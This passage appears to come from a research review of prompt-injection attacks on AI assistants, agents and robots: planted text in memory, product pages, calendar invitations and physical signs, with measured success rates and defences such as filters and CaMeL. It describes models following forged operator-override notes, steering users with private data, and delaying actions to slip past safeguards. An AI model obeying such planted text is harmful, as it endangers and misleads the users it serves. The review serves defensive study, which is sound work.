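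*It Takes Two* counts a fact as leaked once it has been revealed, so the measured rate can rise even when the model is no more likely to leak a fact in the fiftieth task than in the first. If queries were independent, a constant leak rate of about 0.45% per query for each fact would produce a total of 20% after 50 queries. A running total is still a sensible way to measure the harm, because a person whose medical history reaches a landlord has lost that privacy for good.

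The same arithmetic applies to attacks. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell for 0.5% of attempts. With 500 independent exposures at that rate, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. The chance passes one half at 139 exposures. With persistent memory, one success may be all the attacker needs, because the planted text can keep working in later sessions.

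Only reading hostile text counts as an exposure here. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight of every million public web pages. At that rate, an agent would have to read about 60 million random pages to encounter 500 planted instructions, most of which would not be aimed at theft. The calculation is more relevant to an attacker who repeatedly messages one chosen person.

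The exposures are also unlikely to be independent, which can make the true figure lower or higher. It is lower if the same assistants fall for the attack each time. In the extreme case, one assistant in 200 always obeys and the others never do. The average rate is still 0.5%, but after 500 exposures only 0.5% of assistants are affected, not 92%.

MemoryDojo shows a clear example of such clustering, although across repeated tasks after one exposure. With the unimproved text, agents using Letta followed the instruction in 15.3% of later tasks. If these tasks were independent, a sequence of average length would have about a 72% chance of at least one success for the attack. Only 16.7% of sequences had one, so in a given sequence the attack nearly always either failed completely or worked repeatedly.

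The true figure is higher than 92% if each attempt makes the next more likely to work. An attacker who sees the responses can improve the text, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of forged permission. Even failed attempts may affect later ones. Hermes stored a planted claim in 85% of tests when the attacker repeated it across several inputs, because it treated repetition as a sign of importance when writing its summaries. Without an assumption about how the exposures are related, an average success rate of 0.5% per exposure is compatible with any overall chance of success from 0.5% to 100%.

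### Agents that make suggestions unasked

An ambient assistant senses its surroundings continuously or acts without being asked each time. Researchers call an assistant a "proactive agent" if it decides for itself when to make a suggestion. Unprompted suggestions give outsiders more opportunities to manipulate the user, because the user has not asked a question and may have no alternatives in mind.

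*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a company could steer such an agent by controlling only the text about its own product. The study came from a different group than MemHarmBench. The company knew nothing about the user and could not change the facts in the product's public record. Its planted text gave the agent general directions to keep the product at the centre of its proposal, connect it with what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with using it.

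The agent had access to the user's notes or memories, so it could fill in the personal reasons itself. The company benefits from the user's private information without receiving it, so the attack doesn't need a way to send that information out.

Each of the 144 test situations offered three products. GPT-5 was the agent, and six language models took turns playing the user, who could approve a product or refuse. The table gives averages across the six:

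| Test environment | Agent recommends the product: neutral text | With planted text | Simulated user approves it: neutral text | With planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

In ProPerSim, most of the increase came from the agent recommending the product twice as often. Simulated users approved about 73% of its recommendations with the neutral text and 80% with the planted text. In PARE, the proposals also became much more convincing. When GPT-5 played the user, it approved in 43.8% of cases if the agent was told only to focus on the product. Also telling the agent to use personal information raised this to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%.

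Not every approval was a bad outcome, because the company's product always met the user's basic requirements and was better than its rivals in a third of the situations. The harm is clearest in the third where the product was worse on quality and cost. Approval was lower there, but the planted text still persuaded some users in every environment.

In a smaller test, the conversation ran for up to five exchanges about requests that would burden the user, such as taking on unpaid work. The agent promoted the outsider's goal in 92% of the 25 tasks, compared with 32% without the planted text. Full approval rose from two tasks (8%) to six (24%). After the simulated user resisted, 31% of the agent's next replies still supported the goal, compared with 21% without the planted text.

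### What simulated users cannot establish

The study measured the change in the agent's recommendations directly, but its approval rates are much weaker evidence about people, because language models played the users. Given the same tasks and neutral text in TGL, Claude Opus 4.6 approved the company's product in 1.4% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 35.4%, a 25-fold difference, and nothing in the study indicates which model is closer to a real person. Approval increased in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, but the six models may share habits that people lack.

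Real users could be easier or harder to steer than simulated ones. A simulated user reads the whole proposal and has a written list of requirements to check it against. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the product's configuration with one that did not fit the user's needs, and the simulated user rejected every such proposal. A busy person might approve one without noticing. A person might also find an unrequested suggestion annoying, look up reviews or ask a friend.

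Simulations also can't show how trust develops. A simulated user hasn't had months of good advice from the assistant, spends no money and doesn't live with the results of a bad choice. The trial by Sabour and colleagues involved real people, but the participants had asked for advice. Nobody has measured how often real people approve a suggestion that an outsider has inserted into an assistant they already rely on.

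## Physical trials with smart glasses, smart homes and robots

People who use an assistant on a computer have some control over what it reads, because they choose the pages and connect the accounts. Smart glasses and robots take in whatever is in front of their cameras, including anything a stranger has stuck to a wall. Physical prompt injection is a form of indirect prompt injection that exploits this by placing text or sound where a device's sensors will pick it up. The trials below that use it all rely on text.

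### From a printed sign to an answer or a movement

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, give the example of a visually impaired person whose smart glasses describe the surroundings. An attacker puts a sign near some stairs, with instructions to tell anyone who asks that the way ahead is flat. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The wearer asks whether it is safe to walk on, and the glasses take a picture that includes the sign.
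2. The application sends the picture and the question to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Some devices instead use separate text-recognition software and add the words it finds to the context.
3. The model processes the sign along with the rest of the scene. If it treats the sign as an instruction, it answers that the path is flat.
4. The wearer hears the answer and decides whether to take a step.

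A robot's software turns the model's output into movement, so there may be nobody to notice a bad answer before it has an effect.

The attacker never touches the device and usually can't hear the user's question. Li and colleagues therefore wrote signs to suit each place, since people near stairs tend to ask about safety and people near an exit sign tend to ask for directions. They had GPT-5.2 suggest texts of up to 15 words, added each one below photographs of the scene, and kept those that worked for the largest share of likely questions. These texts did better in the main tests than lower-scoring candidates.

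### What distance, angle and light change

A camera has to capture the words clearly enough for the model to read them. The width of a flat sign in the picture is roughly

width in picture = f × w × cos θ / d

where w is the sign's real width, d is its distance, θ is the angle by which it is turned away from the camera, and f depends on the lens. At twice the distance, the sign is half as wide and half as high. At an angle of 60°, it is half as wide but just as high, which squashes the letters.

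Li and colleagues photographed printed signs with a pair of Meta smart glasses and gave the pictures to 12 models. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate fell from 27% at 1 metre to 13% at 2.5 metres. Angle and light mattered less. The rate was 22% from the front and 19% from 45° to the side, and 22% in bright light and 20% in dim light.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested more extreme conditions with cameras on a small ground vehicle. The ranges below cover six models:

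| Condition | Easiest setting | Middle setting | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 m: 81% to 99% | 3 m: 50% to 89% | 5 m: 5% to 36% |
| Viewing angle | 0°: 67% to 99% | 45°: 53% to 82% | 60°: 3% to 31% |
| Blur from rough ground | Clear: 67% to 99% | Moderate: 64% to 82% | Blurry: 25% to 55% |
| Time of day | Day: 61% to 100% | Dusk: 62% to 98% | Night: 55% to 97% |

Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint, which is true up to 45° but not at 60°. Distance also gives less protection than the table suggests if the camera is moving, because a sign too small to read from 5 metres looks larger as the vehicle or wearer approaches.

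Ten volunteers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how easily they could read the words in the pictures. They gave the top rating at 1 and 2 metres, where the attack worked best, and a rating of 2 at 5 metres. A passer-by could therefore usually read a sign that works well on the model.

### Smart glasses

In a July 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested six tasks that a wearer might want help with. They first added the planted text by computer to 600 digital images, 100 for each task. The highest attack success rate in these tests was 96%. They then printed the texts, put them up in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs while wearing the Meta glasses.

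GPT-5.2 judged the answers. For directions, an attack counted as a success only if the tested model gave the wrong direction without mentioning that it came from a sign. This is sensible because a wearer who hears "a sign here says the exit is on the right" might become suspicious.

The table averages the 12 models' rates for the worn-camera photographs. The last column shows the results when software first blurred suspicious text.

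| Task | What the sign made the model do | Success rate | With blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for stairs or obstacles | Say that the way is safe | 49% | 8% |
| Finding an exit | Give the wrong direction | 37% | 3% |
| Analysing a scene | Give the attacker's output instead | 34% | 4% |
| Describing a person | Describe them negatively | 25% | 3% |
| Explaining a poster or notice | Give only negative opinions | 12% | 2% |
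| Reading a book or other text | Use an offensive word | 7% | 0% |

The most affected tasks were those in which a wrong answer could injure someone or send them the wrong way. Results varied widely between models around these averages. On the safety task, the sign worked in every photograph with two of the Qwen models and in none with Gemini 3 Flash or Llama 3.2 11B. Gemini 3 Flash was no safer overall, though, since a sign made it describe people negatively in 92% of cases.

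Nearly all the rates for single models are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from 26 photographs, and one photograph changes a rate by about four percentage points. The abstract gives 60% as the highest rate in real-world settings, but the results show 100% for some models and tasks. The 60% figure may be an average.

Li and colleagues used the glasses only as a camera and themselves passed the photographs to the models. They therefore did not test Meta's own assistant for the glasses, which has its own instructions and may have its own filters. They also did not have anyone walk towards a staircase based on a model's answer.

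It is unknown whether wearers noticed the signs. Li and colleagues claim that wearers do not catch two disguised kinds of sign, but they report no test of this in the main text of their study, and they acknowledge that the planted texts were still fairly noticeable. One kind was in Chinese or German, for wearers who can't read those languages. The other used fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light. The ink glows in visible colours, so a wearer looking at the sign while the light is on could presumably see it too. The disguise may matter little to visually impaired wearers, who rely most on the assistant's answer and may not be able to see the sign in any form.

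The blurring software finds text in the picture and has a language model score each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The software blurs anything that scores above 0.7 and leaves other signs readable. Li and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary use as limited but give no figure. They also tried a method that compares the model's internal descriptions of the original and blurred pictures and moves the parts that differ most towards the blurred version. On Llama 3.2 11B, this cut wrong directions from 35% to 8%, the same result as blurring alone.

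### Calendar invitations that operate a home

An attack can also begin with digital text and end with a physical effect. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Google's Gemini through calendar invitations, which anyone can send to a person whose email address they know. They planted instructions in an invitation's title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the title entered Gemini's context with the rest of the calendar.

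In another zero-click attack, the researchers used this method to turn off the lights, open the shutters and switch on a boiler in a Tel Aviv flat. They instructed Gemini to wait for the user's next message, even a simple "thanks", before operating anything. The delay separated the command from the untrusted text that had caused it, which helped the attack get past Google's safeguards.

Other versions leaked data. Gemini could put details from the user's email or calendar into a web address and then open it. On an Android phone, it could open a page that revealed the user's approximate location, or join a video call that showed the attacker what the camera saw. In these cases, the data left through another app on the phone.

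The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google introduced defences before they published in August. The defences included asking users to confirm sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and using software to detect planted instructions. Google told Wired that criminals had not used the attacks. Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and rated the risk remaining after the defences as very low to medium. These ratings are judgements about likelihood and harm, not measured success rates.

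This is the strongest evidence of a physical effect in these trials, because the assistant and the devices were real products that people had in their homes. It still has the usual limits of a demonstration. Requiring users to confirm actions would probably stop most attempts to open a shutter, although users who have to approve every change to the lights may start approving without looking.

### A note on a robot's worktable

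*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a printed note could change a robot arm's plan. The researchers put plastic fruit and vegetables on a table with red, green and blue baskets, and photographed it from above. They gave a vision-language model the photograph and a command to put a fruit in the blue basket. The model returned the item to pick up, the basket, the steps to take and a short explanation.

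There were 20 attack notes and one harmless note that wished the reader a nice day. The researchers photographed each in three layouts of the table and used three wordings of the command. With three models and ten repeats, this made

3 models × 3 layouts × 3 commands × 21 notes × 10 repeats = 5,670 trials

The ten repeats used the same picture, with settings that keep the model's output as constant as possible, so the trials cover only 567 different cases.

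An attack succeeded if the plan matched what the note asked for. The harmless note never led to a wrong plan of this kind. The attack notes gave these results, averaged over the three commands:

| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a place, such as a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced the sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority | 72% | 70% | 11% |
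| Contradicted the command | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A more detailed command made the robot more vulnerable to notes that replaced the sorting rule. These notes never worked when the command only named a basket. When the operator spelled out the rule for fruit, vegetables and everything else, they worked in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

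The claims of authority raise the problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described with forged emails. One note claimed that the blue basket was disabled. A factory worker who saw such a sign might well stop and ask, because it could be true. The model couldn't ask, because it had to name one of the three baskets. If its plan used a different basket, the attack counted as a success, although the test format was partly responsible.

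#### What the models wrote about the notes

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. One model wrote that an operator's override took precedence over the original instruction. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the text and knowingly deferred to it, which they call "conscious" compromise.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the notes are unlikely to have worked by confusing the models about what was in the picture. The researchers identified references by searching for words such as "sign", "note" and "override", some of which can appear for other reasons. The required format also put the explanation after the choice of basket, so the model may have written it to justify a choice it had already made.

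It also suggests a way to catch these attacks, since software could stop any plan whose explanation cites a written instruction. An attacker would then have a reason to tell the model not to mention the note, just as the EchoLeak researchers got Copilot to leave their email out of its citations.

When an attack failed, the model usually did not mention the note in its explanation. Gemini openly rejected the note in 30% of failed attacks, Qwen in 20% and GPT-4o in 11%. Samarakoon and colleagues think that Qwen resisted because it gave little attention to written text, and that a more eye-catching note might succeed. The glasses trial gives this some support, because a similar model, Qwen3-VL-30B, gave the wrong direction in 96% of the photographs that included a sign with instructions to do so. Samarakoon and colleagues also write that Qwen complied every time it mentioned a note, which contradicts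 their 20% figure for its open rejections.

#### Three ways to protect the arm

The researchers repeated the attacks with three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore written text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
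| Covering all text in the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but that task requires no reading. A robot that fetches medicine or finds a warehouse shelf needs to read the labels that the most effective defence would hide. The attackers also did not adapt their notes to the defences, so the zeros apply only to these 20 notes.

### A ground vehicle that obeys a sign

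In January 2026, Ling and colleagues used a vehicle that sent pictures to a server, where a model chose actions such as turning left, moving forward or stopping, and the server then controlled the vehicle. They placed signs in an office, on one floor of a building and beside an outdoor road. The attack success rate ranged from 80% with Llama 3.2 90B to 98% with three other models.

These signs addressed the model as Nova, the name the researchers had given it. In a small test, all four models obeyed a sign with the right name and ignored one with the wrong name. Only two obeyed a sign with no name. The name of a commercial assistant is public, so an attacker could easily use it. Giving a robot a private name might protect it a little, although anyone who overhears the name could put it on a sign.

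The researchers inserted many candidate texts into pictures at random positions and sizes, and chose the one a model read most accurately. They placed it in the part of the scene to which a separate image model gave the most weight. In one comparison of three locations, the same sign succeeded 87% of the time at the best and 70% at the worst.

An attack counted as a success if a target word, such as "stop", appeared in the model's output, so it would have counted even if the model mentioned the sign's order to stop and then refused it. The vehicle's next action did not affect the score. This loose scoring is probably one reason these rates are so much higher than those for the glasses. Other likely reasons are the use of the model's name and the age of the models, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

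Ling and colleagues found that covering all the text in the picture was the best defence, as in the robot arm study. Covering only certain keywords worked less well, because a harmful sign can consist of ordinary words. But a navigation system that sees no text could not find a shop by its sign.

### When one model directs several robots

Robots that work together may share a model, so a sign that one robot sees could affect the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied this in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini directed up to three robots to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The planted text was a kitchen notice claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be destroyed.

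The researchers added the notice's words directly to the list of things that a simulated robot had observed, rather than having the robot read them through a camera. They call their success rates an upper bound because real text recognition would sometimes fail. The bound holds for this model and this notice, but a better notice or a different model could produce higher rates.

A single call to the model normally contained every robot's observations and returned an action for each robot. When the notice was in Alice's observations, Bob tried to break at least one of the objects in each of the five runs, although his own observations didn't mention contamination. When the notice was in Bob's observations, Alice never took part. With three robots, a notice given to Alice affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, while one given to Charlie affected neither Alice nor Bob.

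Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the robots, arguing that the model chooses Alice's action before it reaches Bob's observations. That cannot fully explain the result, because the model receives all the observations before it writes any action. It may instead tend to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots had the notice, Bob took about three times as many harmful actions as Alice. Swapping the robots' positions would help distinguish these explanations.

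Five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 55%, Bob would still be affected in all five runs about one time in twenty. Repeating the test with Alice affected Bob in only three of five runs.

In 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs with planted text, the robots achieved the attacker's goal and also finished their own task, so the damage would be hard to notice from the result. Longer attacks were harder to carry out through observations. With one robot, three kinds of planted text completed an average of 63% of the items on the attacker's list when there were two, and 15% when the robot had to take four linked steps to shut a knife in a microwave.

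Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped Alice's notice from affecting Bob in all five runs, though Alice still obeyed it. The robots still shared a memory and a planner. The researchers then wrote a notice claiming that the egg was contaminating the food Bob was carrying, so that breaking it would seem to help with his task. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's explanations in four. He broke the egg in one run, after finishing his task. The result resembles the finding by Korgul and colleagues that planted text works better when it fits the task, but it depends on a single run.

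### Which steps used real equipment

A complete physical attack runs from text in the world, through a device's own sensors and software, to a movement or a person's decision. Most of the trials cover only part of this:

| Study | Real equipment | Simulated or not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Printed signs, indoor settings and a camera worn on the face | The glasses' own assistant and the wearer's response |
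| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini and household devices | An attack on someone who did not know about it |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Printed notes, a worktable and a camera | Movement of the arm |
| Ling and colleagues | Signs, and a moving vehicle with a camera and remote control | Whether the vehicle moved as the sign demanded |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | None | The kitchen, the robots and the reading of the notice |

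The injuries the researchers warn about are projections. Samarakoon and colleagues open their paper with a picture of a note on a coffee cup that would make a robot arm extend fully towards a person, but they tested only where the arm would put fruit. A real arm may also have speed limits, force sensors or software that rejects dangerous movements, and a harmful plan from the model would have to get past these to hurt anyone.

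*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that use large AI models, describes a separate experiment in which Robey and colleagues used typed prompts to make a commercial robot, the Unitree Go2, physically carry out harmful behaviour. The attacker in that experiment could communicate with the robot directly. Together, the two results suggest that a sign could make a robot move dangerously, but neither experiment tested the whole sequence from sign to movement.

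Gong and colleagues find a similar gap in tests of defences built into the model. Researchers often check whether the model refuses in words, but seldom trace the result through planning to physical action. The review notes that a robot's model can refuse a request in its reply and still produce the unsafe action.

### What a home robot reveals without pictures

A home robot can reveal a good deal of private information even if its company promises that pictures never leave the house, because it may send maps, lists of objects or the location of a target to an online service that helps it plan. In September, *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) tested what the recipient could infer from such data. The attacker doesn't need to plant any instructions, and could be a curious company, a hacked online service or someone with access to stored logs.

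The researchers trained software on 80 of 120 simulated household scenes, tuned it on 20 and tested it on the remaining 20. They then repeated the navigation tests in 120 simulated houses, again without a physical robot.

#### Maps

A robot needs to know where the floor is clear in order to navigate. Xu and Ayday compared three maps with no object names: one with true measurements, one rescaled to hide the size and position of the space, and one that recorded only which points connect. The robot navigated equally well with all three. An attacker received a slightly altered copy of a map and had to pick the matching scene out of 20, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

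| Map | Matched correctly, main test | Matched correctly, simulated houses |
|---|---|---|
| True measurements | 97.0% | 100% |
| Rescaled measurements | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| Connections only | 78.2% | 49.7% |

In the main test, the map of connections was easier to match than the rescaled map, even though it contains the least explicit detail. In the simulated houses, the rescaled map was easier to match, so neither is always more private. Matching was also easier than it would be in a real attack, because the copies came from the same map. If a robot mapped a home again after someone had moved the furniture, the new map would be less similar to the old one.

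The shape of the clear floor also gave away what kind of room it was and whether it contained privacy-sensitive objects. Xu and Ayday score these inferences with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is an average over the categories, and a perfect score is 1. For sensitive objects, the map with true measurements gave a score of 0.928, compared with 0.444 for always giving the most common answer. With 20 test scenes, 0.928 corresponds to one mistake. Furniture and possessions both tend to depend on the type of room, so the attacker may have recognised a bedroom, for example, and guessed the objects from that.

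#### Objects and errands

A robot needs the position and size of obstacles to avoid collisions. If the obstacles' names are removed, the data still lists a box for each one, and a box with the dimensions of a fridge is probably a fridge. The attacker identified the objects with a score of 0.704 across more than 90 categories, compared with 0.002 for always guessing the most common category. The attacker also recognised the type of room every time.

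Rounding the measurements to one decimal place cut the object score to 0.556 and the robot's collision detection score from 1 to 0.950. The score for inferring sensitive objects rose from 0.844 to 0.928, which appeared to be worse for the household. In a test of this size, that rise is a difference of one scene, so it is little evidence of the effect of rounding.

Errands were easier to protect. When a robot has to fetch an object, it can work out the object's location locally, inside the home, and tell the online service only which area to go to. This lowered the attacker's score for naming the kind of object from 1 to 0.077, and the robot still reached its target 99.5% of the time. But the service still had the room's layout, from which the attacker could infer the room type and sensitive objects as well as before.

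Under contextual integrity, sending a floor map to a planning service so that a robot can clean is a proper flow of information if the household agreed to it. Using the same map to work out what the household owns is a different flow, even though the company already has the data. That second use may still be unacceptable if names are removed from the data.

#### Routines and preferences

A single map shows a home at one moment, but a series of dated maps could show when people are usually out, which room someone has started sleeping in, or that a cot has appeared. Xu and Ayday did not test repeated exports, so this is a projection, though making these inferences would take little more than comparing each map with the next.

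A robot's behaviour can also reveal its owner's habits. A review by Gong and colleagues describes TidyBot, a household robot that learns from a few examples where its owner likes to keep things. Anyone who obtained such a personalised system could infer the owner's habits by watching where it puts objects. The review also covers work by Christie and colleagues, who made the personalised behaviour depend on a secret key. Without the key, the robot returns to its general behaviour. This protects the owner's preferences if someone steals a copy of the system, but not if a visitor watches the robot at work.

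### Robots that try to influence people

None of these trials used a hijacked robot to try to persuade anyone. A robot's physical presence might make it more persuasive than the text assistants in the experiments on people, but the evidence from robots is older and concerns a different situation.

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Serena Booth and colleagues put a robot outside a student dormitory with controlled entry and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone let it in, as did 10 of 14 groups. When the robot appeared to be delivering food for an invented company, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Seven of the eight people who had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb still helped it.

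The researchers operated the robot themselves, so the experiment represents an owner who sends a robot to deceive strangers. If an outsider hijacked a household robot, its users would already know the robot. They might trust it more than the students trusted an unfamiliar one, or they might quickly notice that it was behaving oddly.

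## Tests of defences

Covering all the writing in a robot's view stopped attacks by printed notes, but a robot that can't read labels is less useful. Defences for other assistants also make them less useful. A good test therefore measures how many attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes. It also includes an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, because a defence can do well against a fixed list of familiar attacks and fail against new ones.

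Many of the tests below use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel. Researchers plant instructions in the data the assistant reads and check whether it follows them.

### Training the model

Developers can collect attacks that work and train the model to ignore them. OpenAI does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker drafts a planted instruction, and a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the draft, and OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do, because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning.

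Google trains Gemini on variations of known attacks. Gavish (2026) reports in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this training made attacks less successful without making the model less efficient at ordinary work. The post doesn't give attack rates, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Meta's SecAlign, the specially trained version of Llama that did badly in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test. One AgentDojo attack, in which the planted text posed as an important message from the user, succeeded in 22.1% of cases against the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and 0.8% against SecAlign. When there was no attack, SecAlign completed 78.3% of tasks, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary model, largely because its training also taught it to write tool calls in the correct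 format. That gain hides any harm that training to resist attacks did to task completion. Two similar training methods lowered a smaller Llama model's completion rate from 35% to 18% in one case and 24% in the other.

He and colleagues then tried an adaptive attacker, a program given a description of the defence, feedback on each failure and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded against SecAlign in 24.6% of the cases, compared with 1.6% for a fixed attack.

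### Filtering what the model reads

A filter examines each document before the model receives it, then removes suspicious text or blocks the document. PIGuard is a trained classifier. PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model to delete planted instructions. MELON looks for attacks by rerunning the agent with part of its context masked. He and colleagues tested all three on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Filter | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
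|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | Not tested | 57.6% |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 52.5% | 34.8% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 29.5% | 54.3% |
| MELON | 0.3% | 82.0% | 54.3% |

MELON did best against the fixed attacks but worst against the adaptive attacker, so a developer who compared the filters only on fixed attacks would have chosen the one that the adaptive attacker beat most often. With 500 attempts per case instead of 200, the adaptive attacker's success rate against MELON rose to 90%.

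PIGuard's low completion rate shows the cost of false alarms, which can be a serious problem even for an accurate filter. Suppose a filter screens one million documents, of which 10 are malicious. This is close to the rate of planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages. The filter catches 99% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

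false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. The filter would have to flag at most one harmless document in 100,000 to bring the false alarms down to 10.

The same filter would be more useful where attacks are common. If one document in 100 were malicious, half the alarms would be correct. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the filter does with a flagged document. If it removes a harmless web page, the assistant can often read another, but a user may badly need an email that the filter removed. The 99% figure applies only to attacks like those in the filter's test, and an attacker who can keep rewriting the text will lower it.

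Software can also reword every document instead of deciding which ones to block. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested this on planted text disguised as ordinary material from the same field. Paraphrasing let fewer attacks through than Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter on three families of models, and it didn't make the agents refuse more harmless requests. The benefit varied between models, though, and attacks on financial tasks still sometimes succeeded. Each main condition had only 90 cases and Llama Guard had 45, so the comparison with the filter is tentative.

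### Separating control from data

If an attack gets past a filter, the model is free to act on it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits the damage even when a model obeys planted text. It develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call.
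2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a second model reads the email and returns a value, such as an address. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security rules.

In the inbox example, the hostile email reaches only the second model. It can't add a step that forwards the tax documents, because the program is already complete. It might still make the second model give the program the outsider's address instead of the accountant's. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels exist to deal with this kind of attack, in which the program calls the right tool with the wrong data. For example, a rule could forbid sending tax documents to any address that came from an email.

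He and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 16.9% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 38.0%, and in a timing test under attack the average task took 165 seconds instead of 11. This result contradicts *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Much of the loss in performance comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can change its approach after reading a file, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program.

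He and colleagues did not try their adaptive attacker on CaMeL. This matters less than it would for a filter, because CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter tracking data correctly, not on recognising an attack's wording. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves that, in a formal model of such systems, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that the system treats as trusted. CaMeL's actual software does not fully provide this guarantee, because its interpreter can miss some cases where a value depends on data without copying any of it. A value has this kind of dependency if, for example, a program sets it to "yes" when an email mentions Friday.

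#### Several agents

CaMeL can also fail when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of three agents that were asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Each agent used CaMeL without optional security rules. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent kept to its program, but that program pasted the summary into a message to the agent that handled communications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an extra email to the outsider.

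The researchers' solution sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. The tests used only fixed attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so its result is not evidence of whether CaMeL works.

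On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These losses may therefore shrink as models get better at planning.

#### Agents that use a screen

Planning is harder for an agent that clicks and types, because it has to prepare for many possible screens without seeing any of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an agent kept up to 57% of its performance under CaMeL. This figure covers 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. The protected agent completed 28% of the tasks on the first attempt.

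Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack the plan without adding anything to it. They call it branch steering, because the attacker influences which branch the agent takes. Plans for using the web often include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice made the agent click through to the attacker's site, which the plan allowed. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the task and could roughly predict the plan. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped only some of the fake notices, and having another model check the result did not reliably stop them either.

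The forged refund approval works in the same way. If the program pays a refund when the department head has approved it, a convincing forgery causes the program to take the branch that pays.

### Checking each action

AttriGuard and AgentVisor let the agent read everything and plan as it goes, then check each tool call before it runs.

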